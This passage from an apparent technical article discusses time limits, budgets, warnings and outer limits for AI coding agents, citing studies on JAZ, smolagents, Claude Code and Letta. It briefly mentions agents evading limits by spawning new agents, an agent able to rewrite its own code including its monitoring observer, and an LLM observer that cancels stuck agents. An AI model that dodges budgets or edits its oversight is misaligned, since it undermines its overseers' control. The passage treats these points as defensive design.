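```

This would give the pair search 25 minutes, and the next block would go back to 30 seconds. An agent could choose the time limit by timing the search on a small sample.

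Li and colleagues also ran one of their comparison agents in smolagents, which has no separate time limits for individual blocks, so they had to set one limit for all blocks. This limit must be long when a block starts another agent, because the block doesn't finish until the new agent does. In JAZ, the template for such a handover requests 86,400 seconds, a full day. A single limit long enough for a handover also lets an infinite loop, such as one missing its `i = i + 1`, run for the same amount of time.

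Li and colleagues did not test JAZ both with and without limits set by the model, so their experiments do not show how much the choice of limit matters. The smolagents version passed 34.5 per cent of the student tasks and a similar agent built in JAZ passed 63.3 per cent, but the researchers attribute the difference to problems with smolagents' prompts and interpreter.

Letting the model request a time limit can reduce both errors, but only if the model estimates well. Agents often misjudge how long their programs take, and the agent that tried to compile CompCert kept asking for more time when the compilation was not the problem. A ceiling on requests reduces the harm from bad estimates. In Claude Code, the default limit for a command is 2 minutes and the model can request up to 10, according to Machina. Users can change the default in a settings file, and an example in Anthropic's documentation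 sets it to 5 minutes. If a request exceeds the ceiling, the harness should notify the agent before the program starts, so that the agent can choose a different approach.

### Showing the agent its budget

An agent can plan around a per-task limit only if it knows how much of the budget is left. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks in five stages. One of their harnesses allowed 120 commands per stage and showed the agent after each command how many it had used. They added this count because agents without it tended to use up the whole budget exploring the existing code and submit nothing, which meant failing all of that stage's tests.

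Ma and colleagues mention this as a reason for their design. The observation is useful, but they give no scores for agents without the count, so it doesn't show how many failures the count prevented.

The count also covers only one of the limits. Each command could take up to 120 seconds, and the whole stage up to 2,400 seconds. An agent whose commands all took the full two minutes would run out of time after 20 of them, while the count still showed 100 left. An agent doing heavy computation therefore also needs to see the remaining time.

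A warning before the limit can give the agent time to save its work. JAZ shows a warning when the context is 70 per cent full and includes the code for a handover. A harness could do the same when, say, 80 per cent of the task's time has passed. The agent would see the warning only between runs, so a long run could still use up the remaining time.

### An outer limit that the agent cannot change

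None of these measures removes the need for a limit that the agent does not set. A model that misinterprets the problem may also choose the wrong limit, and a stuck agent may never stop on its own.

Li and colleagues gave Letta, an agent system with its own memory, a task that had no description. With all but one of the prompts they tried, Letta kept searching for a description indefinitely. To get a result without a special prompt, they had the harness remind the agent twice, then mark the task as unfinished and move on.

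The outer limit also has to cover any agents that the first one starts. If each had its own allowance, an agent could get around the limit by repeatedly handing its work to new agents. JAZ lets a developer set a shared budget, such as $5 for an agent and everything it starts.

A second model can intervene before the agent reaches the outer limit. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) used a language model to check on their agent every 30 seconds. It received the agent's messages and tool calls, and could send a warning or cancel an agent that seemed stuck. Such an observer could detect an agent repeating the same approach with small changes, which a check for identical calls would miss. But it can also cancel an agent that is only slow. The study's results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the observer helped.

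Robeyns and colleagues still cancelled any attempt after 300 seconds. Their agent could rewrite its own code, including the observer, which is a good reason to enforce the outer limit somewhere the agent cannot edit. The researchers halved the overall score of timed-out attempts instead of setting it to zero, so a strict per-task time limit can still leave credit for the work done.

### Moving the heavy work

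Sometimes it is best to do the computation somewhere else. Compiled libraries such as NumPy are the easiest option because the agent can use them without leaving the sandbox, but the developer has to install them and set a time limit in addition to any operation limit.

A database is useful when the data is too large to load in each run. To find the average order, an agent can send this query:

```sql
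SELECT AVG(amount) FROM orders;
```

The database reads every row and returns one number, so the agent has no reason to take a sample. The database can also use an index to find particular records without reading the whole table. But without a suitable index, a query that compares every record with every other still makes about 1.25 billion comparisons. The database needs its own time limit, because a query may keep running on the server and slow down other users after the sandbox stops the program that sent it.

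A remote sandbox with a longer limit helps with programs that are only a little too slow. The NumPy search of 60,000 records, for example, runs slightly over smolagents' local limit but would easily finish within the 300 seconds Google Cloud allows. But sending the data to the remote machine takes time, and if the sandbox doesn't keep its state, the agent has to send it again for each run.

In AgenticDataBench, the setup with a remote process did best on the marketing tasks, which hints that this can help, but that setup also differed from the others in further ways. A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the remote process, and then with and without a database.
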